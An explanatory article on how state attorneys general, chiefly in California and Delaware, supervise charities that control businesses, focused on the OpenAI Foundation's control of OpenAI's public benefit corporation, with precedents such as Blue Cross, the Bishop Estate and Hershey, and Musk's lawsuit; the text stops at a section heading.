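# State attorneys general as overseers of nonprofit-controlled AI developers

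## Why do attorneys general oversee charities that control companies?

In the United States, the attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states. The office represents the state in court, and one of its older and less visible duties is to oversee charities and make sure that the people running them use the money for its intended purpose. This work mostly involves hospitals, schools, museums and bequests, but it also covers OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models.

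Charities control many other businesses. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) lists the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex, the Guardian newspaper and the chocolate maker Hershey among the firms controlled by a foundation, charity or trust. Unusually, the body that controls each of these firms has no owner.

### What shareholders do, and what happens without them

In most large companies, the people who own the business do not run it. Managers can take advantage of this by overpaying themselves, working less hard, or buying other companies for prestige. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and corporate law relies mainly on shareholders to limit them. As Hwang and Lund explain, shareholders elect the directors, put proposals to a vote and inspect the company's books. They can also sue directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders who don't want to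 do any of this can sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price drops, which hurts managers who hold stock and makes it harder for the company to raise new money. A low price also attracts bidders, who can buy up the shares and replace the board.

Dent (2014), in *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders*, sets out the standard explanation for why shareholders oversee companies. They get whatever remains after the company has paid its employees, suppliers, lenders and taxes, so they have the strongest reason to look for ways to increase its value.

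A charity that controls a company has no shareholders to elect its directors or sue them. Its sitting directors typically choose their own successors, and donors and beneficiaries usually can't sue them either. The charity also has no share price that would fall when its board does badly. As long as the charity holds the votes that elect the company's board, a bidder could buy every company share on the market and still be unable to change that board.

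*Control Without Ownership*, a Cato Institute research brief, reports that takeovers play a smaller role among nonprofit hospitals, for two possible reasons. Insiders on nonprofit boards have more power to resist a change of control, and acquisitions face more legal hurdles, including, in many states, approval by the attorney general or another authority. The findings fit either reason. If the legal hurdles matter, state oversight is partly making up for the lack of a check, takeovers, that the state's own rules help prevent.

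The company a charity controls may well have other shareholders, and OpenAI's has many. They can sell their shares or sue over their own rights, but they mostly care about what the shares are worth. If the charity's directors neglected its mission in a way that raised the share price, most of these investors would have no reason to complain. So the charity still lacks an owner who would defend its mission, which is what it most needs an owner to do.

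Hwang and Lund think the absence of shareholders matters less than people assume. They argue that a purpose can serve some of the same functions, because it gives managers a direction, motivates employees and gives outsiders a standard to hold the business to. They cite research on American hospitals, in which 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals close each year and the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. According to other figures they cite, foundations with businesses account for more than 70 percent of the value of Denmark's stock market.

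This is decent evidence that a business can do well without shareholders in charge, but weaker evidence that it will stay faithful to its purpose. A hospital can stay open while treating fewer poor patients. A foundation that funds science with profits from beer rarely has to choose between its mission and those profits, but an AI developer with a safety mission could face that choice every time it decides whether a model is ready for release.

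### Charities, trusts and public benefit corporations

American charities take two main legal forms. A nonprofit corporation, such as the OpenAI Foundation, has a board of directors but no shareholders, and it may not pay out its profits to the people who control it. In a charitable trust, such as the one that controls Hershey, trustees hold property for a charitable purpose, usually one set by a donor. Brody notes in *Whose Public?* that the rules for the two forms vary somewhat from state to state.

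Directors and trustees both owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the purpose or people they serve. Care means paying attention and making decisions with reasonable diligence. Loyalty means putting the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests. The law generally holds trustees to a stricter standard than nonprofit directors.

Attorneys general look after charitable assets, which by law must go to the charity's stated purpose and may not pass to private owners for less than fair value. These assets include a charity's shares in a company as well as its cash and buildings. If a charity gives up a valuable stake in a business, someone has to check what it received in return.

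Despite its name, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Its charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh along with profit, and it can pay dividends to its shareholders. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC" from here on), is a company of this kind, and the charity controls it.

### Who speaks for the beneficiaries

If a trustee steals money that a man left in trust for his niece, she can go to court. But a charity usually exists for a broad group, such as the sick of a city or students who haven't been born yet, and no particular person in that group has a clear claim to enforce.

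Under English law, the king supervised charities as *parens patriae*, father of the country, and acted through his attorney general. The American states inherited this doctrine, and Brody quotes a Kentucky court that still relied on it in 1959. Virtually every state attorney general now oversees charitable trusts, though state laws differ on how much authority the office has over nonprofit corporations. Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations*, a law course text from autumn 2026, notes that attorneys general are often the only body responsible for charities, in a nonprofit sector of 1.8 million organizations.

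The attorney general speaks for a charity's beneficiaries but does not own the charity. Brody insists that nonprofit assets do not belong to the government, and that the public a charity serves need not be the general public. Founders, funders and boards, not the state, choose whom a charity serves. On this view, an attorney general should pursue directors who enrich themselves but leave alone a board that makes an honest decision the attorney general dislikes. Brody admits that this line is hard to maintain. An official who believes a board has ignored "the community" can easily come to see an unpopular decision as a disloyal one.

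The attorney general's role is about as broad as it can be in OpenAI's case. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". An official who answers to the voters of one small state therefore represents everyone alive in this matter. This makes oversight simpler in that nobody falls outside the group the charity is meant to serve, but harder because a board can defend almost any decision as good for humanity. The attorney general has less to measure such a decision against than with a purpose like "a school for orphans".

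California also has a role because OpenAI has its headquarters there. *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non Profit Organizations* points out that when a charity organizes in one state and operates in another, it can be unclear which state's law applies to a given question. In OpenAI's case, the two attorneys general worked together. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the office's aim in traditional terms, as making sure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose".

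### What the federal tax authority covers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also regulates charities, but its concern is the tax exemption. To qualify, an organization must pursue charitable purposes, keep its earnings from going to insiders and stay out of election campaigns. The IRS can tax insiders who take excessive benefits and can revoke the organization's exemption. Brody describes federal tax law as a uniform minimum, with the states responsible for the rest.

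The IRS does not choose a charity's directors, and it does not judge whether they have pursued the charity's particular mission well or whether a company they control has released a product too soon. Its heaviest penalty, revoking the charity's tax exemption, leaves less money for beneficiaries and may leave the board that caused the trouble in charge. The IRS helps outsiders most by requiring charities to file a yearly return that the public can read.

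### How OpenAI reached its present structure

- In 2015, OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.
- In 2019, the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money, kept control of it and, as the newsletter Obsolete recounts, capped the profits that investors could make.
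- In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.
- In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares but which it would no longer control.
- In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI withdrew the plan to end nonprofit control, though not the plan to remove the profit caps.
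- On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring (officially a "recapitalization"), with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new PBC and both attorneys general agreeing, on conditions, not to oppose it.

The clearest test so far of the charity's control in practice came in 2023. The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but when it did, employees and investors, who had no vote in the nonprofit, got the decision reversed in less than a week.

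### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

Ownership and control are separate at OpenAI. The ownership figures below come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and describe the PBC when the restructuring closed.

| Holder | Share of the PBC, October 2025 | Power over the PBC's board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent, plus a warrant | Appoints all directors and can replace them |
| Microsoft | About 27 percent | Cannot appoint directors |
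| Current and former employees, other investors | 47 percent | Cannot appoint directors |

The warrant is a right to receive more shares after 15 years if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold by then.

These percentages have probably changed. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the round alone would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to about 22 percent.

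The Foundation's control would not have shrunk with its financial stake, because it appoints directors through special Class N shares, which are separate from that stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that has pressed regulators to act on OpenAI, and they raise this as a warning to investors, since OpenAI has filed its initial paperwork to go public. Shareholders who buy in that offering will be able to sell if they are unhappy, but the Foundation will still pick the directors.

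The Foundation has kept its stake for now. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with about $140.2 billion in the PBC's equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the country by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of its wealth therefore depends on the company it is supposed to restrain. If the Foundation's directors held back a profitable model for safety reasons, they could shrink their own charity's endowment.

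Foundation directors who overruled the PBC's board would also, for the most part, be overruling themselves. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors, all of whom sit on both boards except Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, told Obsolete's readers that the power to hire and fire the PBC's directors is worth much less when the same people hold both positions.

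Todor Markov, another former employee, was somewhat less pessimistic in the same article. The Foundation's directors still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission, even if they also sit on another board, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

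## What can an attorney general do about charitable assets?

An attorney general who thinks a charity's board is misusing the charity's property can collect information, question people under oath, negotiate with the board and file a lawsuit, usually in about that order. If the board concedes early, the dispute may never reach court. With a few exceptions, only a judge can remove directors or cancel a sale.

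### Where the powers come from

California's main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), which begins at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, making charities follow their founding documents, and protecting their assets. It also confirms the office's powers under the common law, which is law made by judges' decisions. If no statute fits the problem, the attorney general can rely on the older duty to enforce charitable trusts.

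In April 2025, a coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to use these powers against OpenAI. It included more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is a useful guide to the law, but its signatories were advocates who interpreted most doubtful points in favor of a lawsuit.

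The petitioners point out that the Supervision Act applies to charities formed outside California. Section 12582.1 covers any "foreign corporation", meaning one formed elsewhere, that does business or holds property in the state for charitable purposes. The Foundation qualifies because its headquarters are in California, and it joined the attorney general's charity registry in 2017.

California judges have also extended trust law to charities that aren't trusts. A nonprofit corporation, unlike a trustee, owns its property outright. But *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to both attorneys general, cites decisions that treat a charitable corporation's assets as held in trust for the purposes in its founding documents. The board therefore can't gather property for one charitable purpose and spend it on another. This holds even if the new purpose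 is very worthy, since "the issue is not the desirability of the new use", according to a 1977 California ruling on a hospital that the letter quotes.

The petitioners apply this doctrine broadly. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation stated that it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", and a later amendment dropped the phrase. They argue that donations made before the amendment, and the products OpenAI built with them, remain bound to the original purpose. That case looks hard to win, because the promise was always vague and the petitioners concede that there are reasons to worry about open source AI.

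In Delaware, the main authority is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 court decision in a dispute over a family foundation. Charles Oberly was the state's attorney general. Under the ruling, as quoted by Hedley and colleagues, the people who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatens those goals or assets is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers) and does not bind the corporation, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. This is much stricter than ordinary business law, under which judges usually defer to directors who have no conflict of interest. The ruling also makes the attorney general responsible for protecting beneficiaries.

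Delaware's corporation statute also lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. A judge seems very unlikely to do this to a charity that controls one of the world's most valuable companies, so the threat probably adds little to the attorney general's authority under *Oberly*.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, first asserted this role in court in December 2024, when she filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that the brief revealed the state's review of OpenAI's plans. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Jennings also warned that the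 parties had paid too little attention to the public's interest, and committed to protecting OpenAI's mission. The judge accepted the brief, as the essay *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* notes. Filing such a brief takes little effort, and it lets an attorney general warn everyone involved that a settlement between the parties won't resolve the matter with the state.

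### Which state's law governs OpenAI

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs how it runs itself. The Foundation was formed in Delaware. The petitioners accept that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but not the Foundation's assets. They rely on *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California decision that recognizes an exception when another state has a "more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. They argue that OpenAI has always had its headquarters in California, built up its charitable assets there, and had little or no contact with Delaware.

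But a single decision can fall on both sides of this line. When the Foundation's board agreed to exchange its rights in the old for-profit company for shares in the PBC, it was exercising its judgment as a board, which is an internal affair, and also disposing of charitable assets.

In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers chose not to argue about the attorney general's authority or the choice between the two states' laws. They wrote that these questions were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. They conceded nothing, so OpenAI could still raise these arguments if the cooperation ended.

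In October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding about the restructuring ("the California agreement"). Its opening clauses state that the attorney general's authority under the Supervision Act extends to out-of-state charities such as the Foundation. But its later terms apply Delaware law to the directors' duties and send disputes under the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A California judge could therefore decide whether the Foundation's directors had met a Delaware standard.

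Because OpenAI signed this document, it would have trouble arguing that California has no authority over the Foundation, but it would have more room to dispute how far that authority extends. The extent of California's authority matters little while California and Delaware agree. If California wanted to sue over something Delaware was willing to accept, OpenAI would have strong reason to contest that authority again.

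### How an attorney general finds out what a charity is doing

Charities in California register with the attorney general and file regular financial reports, which the public can read. The reports help with problems that develop slowly, such as rising salaries or a shrinking endowment. They are much less useful for stopping a deal, because they usually arrive after it.

In OpenAI's 2019 restructuring, for example, the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into a new for-profit company. The petitioners argue that state law required it to report this transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had announced the change publicly and reported it to the office, and that the nonprofit received fair market value, based on an independent valuation. But the report it cites is an annual registration form from November 2020, about 20 months after the announcement. If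 the office first learned of the transfer from that form, it could only have tried to undo the deal.

California Corporations Code section 5913 requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of "all or substantially all" of its assets, unless the transaction is part of its regular activities. *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, a set of rules in the California Code of Regulations, defines "substantially all" as at least 75 percent of the value of everything the charity holds, either now or at any time in the previous six months.

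A transaction meets the 75 percent test if it reaches the threshold by either book value or market value. This matters for a research organization, whose inventions may have almost no book value but be worth more than everything else it owns. A charity can't avoid the test by splitting one sale into several small ones, because the attorney general can count related transactions as one. The notice must contain all material facts, including any opposition the charity knows of or expects, and the office does not treat an incomplete notice as filed.

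Even so, the threshold is high for a charity as rich as the Foundation. At the end of 2025, three quarters of its PBC holdings came to about $125 billion, so it could have sold $100 billion of stock in a single, unrelated sale without triggering this rule. The Corporations Code rules are also less certain to apply to a Delaware charity than the Supervision Act, which explicitly covers out-of-state corporations.

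Formal notice may make little practical difference when a large deal is already in the news. OpenAI gave California notice of its restructuring on October 10 and 13, 2025, and completed it on October 28. By then, California and Delaware had been asking questions for about a year. The Delaware Department of Justice says Attorney General Jennings opened the state's review in October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans.

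An inquiry often begins with a letter. On December 6, 2024, a California deputy attorney general wrote to ask OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, as The Markup (2025) reported. The deputy also reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose.

If a charity's answers are incomplete, the attorney general can compel fuller ones. Government Code section 12588 allows the office to summon people to testify under oath and to demand books, papers and evidence of assets and payments. The power covers any "corporation, or other person", which presumably includes investors, banks and former employees. The inquiry must aim to find out whether the charity is carrying out its purposes, but the attorney general doesn't need to prove wrongdoing first. Section 5250 of the Corporations Code, in a 2007 text titled *Examination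 By Attorney General*, makes a charitable corporation "subject at all times to examination".

### Approving a deal and objecting to one

What happens after the attorney general has the facts depends on what the charity wants to do. For some transactions, a charity needs permission. For most, it only has to give notice, or may choose to. The main California rules look like this:

| What the charity wants to do | What it needs from the attorney general | If the attorney general does nothing |
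|---|---|---|
| Sell or transfer a hospital | Written consent | The charity can't go ahead |
| Lend money to one of its directors | Approval | The charity can't go ahead |
| Sell substantially all of its other assets | Nothing, but it must give 20 days' notice | The charity can go ahead |
| Make a deal in which a director has a material financial interest | Nothing, but it may give notice or ask for approval | The deal can go ahead, and a court may later undo it |
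| Amend its articles of incorporation | Nothing, but it may ask for a ruling | The charity can go ahead, and the attorney general may still object |

The consent rule for hospitals comes from Corporations Code section 5920 and a companion section. Before deciding whether to consent, the attorney general must hold at least one public meeting in the county where the hospital is, under section 5916.

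A charity doesn't have to tell the attorney general about a deal with one of its own directors, but it has good reasons to. If the attorney general approves the deal, no one can get a remedy for it in court afterward. If the charity only gives notice, lawsuits over the deal must be filed within two years of the notice. The office can also decline to comment, in which case that deadline is the charity's only protection.

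Consent and notice rules differ in who has to go to court. A hospital that can't get the attorney general's consent must sue the state to proceed. If the rule requires only notice, the attorney general must sue to stop the deal and persuade a judge that it violates the charity's purposes or the directors' duties. A twenty-day notice period leaves very little time to prepare such a case from scratch.

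A hospital would have needed California's consent for such a restructuring, but no law required OpenAI to get that kind of consent from either state. This is why the two states ended their reviews with cautiously worded documents, neither of which certified that the restructuring was a good idea. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection. California's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so the state could argue that its promise no longer held if such an omission came to light.

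OpenAI spent months negotiating with officials who could not veto its plans, probably because even a lawsuit that the states eventually lost could have lasted longer than its recent investors were prepared to wait. OpenAI told Bonta that the investments it had recently secured depended on "near-term structure changes". In a court filing that Hedley and colleagues quote, it acknowledged that some investors could take their money back with interest if the company failed to simplify its structure.

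While the restructuring was pending, the attorneys general's power to object was almost as strong as a veto. They have had less leverage since it closed. An official who wants a change now has to enforce a promise already made or ask a judge to unwind a completed transaction after new shareholders have bought in.

### What a court can order

If negotiation fails, the attorney general can ask a court for several remedies:

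- An accounting forces the board to show what the charity received, what it spent and what it still owns. The petitioners complained that nobody outside OpenAI could trace how the nonprofit's share had changed as investors came in.
- An injunction stops a transaction or orders the board to do something. Pennsylvania's attorney general used one in 2002 to block the sale of the Hershey chocolate company.
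- Repayment makes directors or other insiders return what they took or make good what the charity lost through their breach of duty.
- Removal takes a director off the board. California's Corporations Code provides for it in cases of fraud.
- Dissolution closes the charity down. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged California to consider it for OpenAI, and noted that a charity's failure to carry out its purposes is one of the legal grounds.
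- Redirection moves the assets to another charity with a similar purpose. Lawyers call the underlying doctrine *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

An accounting or an injunction would work against an AI developer much as it would against any other charity. The other remedies fit less well. No director could repay more than a small fraction of a loss of tens of billions of dollars. If a court removed one of the Foundation's directors, the remaining directors would normally choose the replacement, unless the court also made that choice. Dissolving the Foundation would leave the PBC running, and the court would have to find someone else to hold the Class N shares that control it.

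OpenAI's critics also disagreed about what a court should protect. The petitioners wanted the state to establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Hedley and colleagues argued that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading AI developer, because no amount of money would buy the same influence over how the technology develops. They compared such a sale to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

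Hedley and colleagues have the better reading of OpenAI's purpose, which concerns how artificial general intelligence turns out for humanity, not funding charity in general. But a court could carry out the petitioners' remedy more easily, because a judge can hire an appraiser to value a block of shares. Deciding whether a board has used its control of a company well enough is much harder, and a judge would probably defer to the directors unless they had plainly stopped trying.

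Attorneys general can also sue an AI company under consumer-protection or public-nuisance law, as they could any other business. These powers do not depend on whether a charity controls the company.

### Blue Cross of California

The petitioners' model was a series of deals in the 1990s in which nonprofit health plans became for-profit companies. One of the petition's signatories, the California Wellness Foundation, was created through such a deal. According to the San Francisco Foundation, it began with the charitable assets of the health plan Health Net.

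The largest of these cases involved Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993, Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about 20 percent of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million. The nonprofit kept control of WellPoint and the rest of the shares. It argued that it had not converted to a for-profit business and therefore owed the public no payment for its assets.

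California's Department of Corporations, which licensed health plans, initially let the arrangement go ahead. After consumer groups and legislators objected, the department insisted that the full value of the nonprofit's assets go to charity. In 1996, Blue Cross completed a conversion that endowed two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with a combined $3 billion or so.

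OpenAI gave two reasons why these cases did not apply to it. The first was that its nonprofit was not converting, since it would keep control of the new company. Blue Cross took much the same position in 1993 and had to abandon it, which weakens OpenAI's argument. However, Blue Cross eventually gave up control, while OpenAI's Foundation has kept it.

OpenAI's second reason is more persuasive. The company argued that the health cases rested on specific statutes, such as the one on transfers of health facilities, that do not cover an AI company. In the Blue Cross case, the pressure came mainly from an agency that could withhold approval from a business that needed a license. No agency licensed OpenAI in that way. Blue Cross is good evidence that a state can value a charity's stake in a business and get billions of dollars for the public, but much weaker evidence that an attorney general could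 do the same by threatening to sue.

### The Bishop Estate

Hawaii's attorney general took the Bishop Estate, one of the richest charities in the country, to court. Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess who died in 1884, left her land in this trust to support the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s, some estimates valued the trust at as much as $10 billion. Its five trustees each received close to $1 million a year. The justices of the state's supreme court chose them, often picking people with political connections.

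In August 1997, a federal judge, a law professor and three other prominent residents of Hawaii published an essay called "Broken Trust" in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, accusing the trustees of serious misconduct. Within days, the governor told the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. The trustees fought Bronster's subpoenas. In September 1998, Bronster asked a court to remove them permanently, alleging that they had enriched themselves and mismanaged the trust.

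The decisive pressure came from the IRS, which had been auditing the estate and threatened to revoke its tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May 1999, a judge removed one trustee in a separate suit that two others had brought. The next day, another judge suspended four of the five and accepted the fifth's resignation. By the end of the year, all five had left for good.

The case shows that an attorney general can help remove a whole board, even a rich and well-connected one. It was also easier in some ways than a case against an AI developer's board would be. The trustees' pay was public and shocking, and anyone could see how it harmed the schools. A dispute over whether OpenAI's directors had given enough weight to safety would depend on technical judgments, and the directors could bring their own experts to defend them. Removing the Hawaii trustees also took 21 months from the essay's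 publication, and an AI developer could release several new models in that time.

Bronster lost her job in April 1999, about a week before the judges removed the trustees, when the state senate refused to confirm her for a second term. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general with the senate's consent.

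## Can donors, beneficiaries or the public sue instead?

Donors, beneficiaries and members of the public usually can't sue. In 2026, however, Elon Musk took OpenAI to a jury trial over about $38 million he had donated to the nonprofit in its early years. He lost because he had sued too late, and no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### Who has standing to sue a charity

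Standing is the legal right to bring a matter before a court. A plaintiff normally has to show a loss of their own. Pennsylvania's judges, for example, ask whether a person's interest in the outcome is substantial, direct and immediate. This requirement works well enough for a broken contract, but it bars nearly everyone from suing a charity, because a loss shared equally with the rest of the public does not qualify.

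Courts bar the public from suing mainly to protect charities from what California's Supreme Court called "harassing litigation" in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). If anyone could sue, a charity might have to defend every unpopular decision in court, paying its lawyers with money meant for its beneficiaries.

But *Holt* also allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. Until then, only the attorney general could do so in California, as Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, recounts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Trustees are few and already responsible for the charity, so the *Holt* court did not expect many lawsuits from them.

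Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now sets out who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. The list includes the corporation itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and relators, who are private people the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. Relators let the state use their money and lawyers, but they don't help if the attorney general is unwilling to act.

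A sitting director is probably the best placed of these people to sue, since directors see the board's papers, but they lose the right to sue when they leave. In a motion asking the judge to decide Musk's case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) cited a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, *Turner v. Victoria*, for the rule that past directors do not have standing. A board can therefore end a dissenting director's right to sue by voting that director out. Under this rule, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Sam Altman returned in 2023, could not have sued afterward. OpenAI also argued that section 5142 doesn't apply to charities formed in Delaware.

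Donors have traditionally had no more right to sue than strangers, unless they kept a right to take the gift back. In a 2005 California case, a foundation had endowed a chair in heart surgery at UCLA and required that the money go to another medical school if UCLA broke the gift's terms. The court let the foundation sue. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, went further in 2012 and listed the settlor, the person who creates a trust, among those who can enforce it. Musk's case depended partly on whether California had accepted this broader rule.

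### The Hershey alumni

Milton and Catherine Hershey founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909 and funded it through a charitable trust. In 1930, at Milton Hershey's direction, former pupils and an ex-superintendent formed an alumni association. Around 1990, the association came to believe that the trustees were diverting money from the orphans and took its concerns to the state attorney general.

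The attorney general's office investigated, partly with the association's money, and concluded that the trustees were not following the trust's intent. In 2002, the office, the school and the trust company signed an agreement on how to run the trust. *In Re Milton Hershey School* (Pellegrini, 2005) described it as prohibiting conflicts of interest and other conduct harmful to the orphans. In 2003, the parties changed the agreement so much that they effectively canceled it.

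The association asked a court to restore the 2002 agreement and appoint someone to represent the children. It was challenging the attorney general's decision as much as the trustees'. The trial court dismissed the case, but an intermediate court revived it in 2005 by four votes to three. The majority weighed five things:

- how extraordinary the trustees' conduct and the requested remedy were
- whether there was fraud or misconduct
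- whether the attorney general was available and effective
- who the beneficiaries were and how they related to the charity
- any other circumstances particular to the case

The majority noted that the trust had more than $5 billion while the school was serving fewer children. It thought there was almost no risk of a frivolous lawsuit from an association that had worked with the school for 70 years.

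The attorney general, the school and the trust company all appealed. Attorneys general in several other states filed briefs against the alumni, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007). In December 2006, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the alumni association had no standing.

Justice Eakin, who wrote the opinion in *In re Milton Hershey School*, reasoned that the alumni association "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the case. Under the deed of trust, pupils stopped being beneficiaries when they graduated. The deed never mentioned the association, although the Hersheys could have amended it to give the alumni a role.

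Eakin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Catholic diocese of Pittsburgh could sue a foundation because the founder had given its bishop a part in choosing scholarship recipients. The Hersheys had not set up their school's graduates as a "shadow board". Eakin wrote that the alumni's concern was "real and commendable" but did not replace an actual interest. If they disliked the 2003 agreement, their dispute was with the attorney general and did not entitle them to sue.

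This is a sensible reading of the deed, but it left nobody well placed to question the attorney general's change of mind. The beneficiaries were schoolchildren, and the outsiders who knew the school best could not ask a judge to look at the new agreement. The opinion suggests that founders of future charities who want outsiders to enforce the charity's purpose can give them a formal role in its founding documents.

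### Musk's charitable-trust theory

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a larger one in federal court in August. With xAI, he eventually brought 26 claims, including fraud, breach of contract and antitrust violations. The most important claim for charity law was breach of charitable trust.

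Creating a charitable trust requires an intention to create one, property, and a charitable purpose. Musk said his gifts met this test because he made them on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would make its technology open source. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching the trust by building a closed, profit-seeking company.

He donated $5 million a quarter in 2016 and part of 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent, which he paid until September 2020. Earlier court papers gave a total of $44 million.

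No document set out the terms of Musk's gifts to OpenAI, so he relied on emails. In September 2017, he wrote to his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The emails appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

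Musk had also given the money indirectly. Some went through YC.org, a nonprofit that received donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI.

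### The attempt to bring in California

Musk needed the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, for one of his claims. Section 5233 of the Corporations Code lets certain insiders and relators sue over self-dealing (transactions in which a director has a material financial interest), but only if the attorney general is also a party. Musk asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff and, when he got no answer, named him as a defendant in November 2024.

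Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), he argued that the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court, barred the suit against him and that Musk had not stated a valid claim against him.

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim for lack of standing because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, was a current director, officer or relator. No other claim involved Bonta, so two months later *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) denied his motion as moot, without deciding whether a private plaintiff can force an attorney general into a federal case.

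Bonta's office had refused to make Musk a relator. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote in April that his request did not serve the public interest, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets "for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake. Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. The office declined to reconsider in June.

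Noble's reasoning was fair in Musk's case, but the general rule puts private plaintiffs in an awkward position, because they need a personal interest to sue in their own name but shouldn't have one when suing in the state's name. The ideal relator is a disinterested person willing to pay for years of litigation, and there are probably few such people.

### How the trust claim reached a jury

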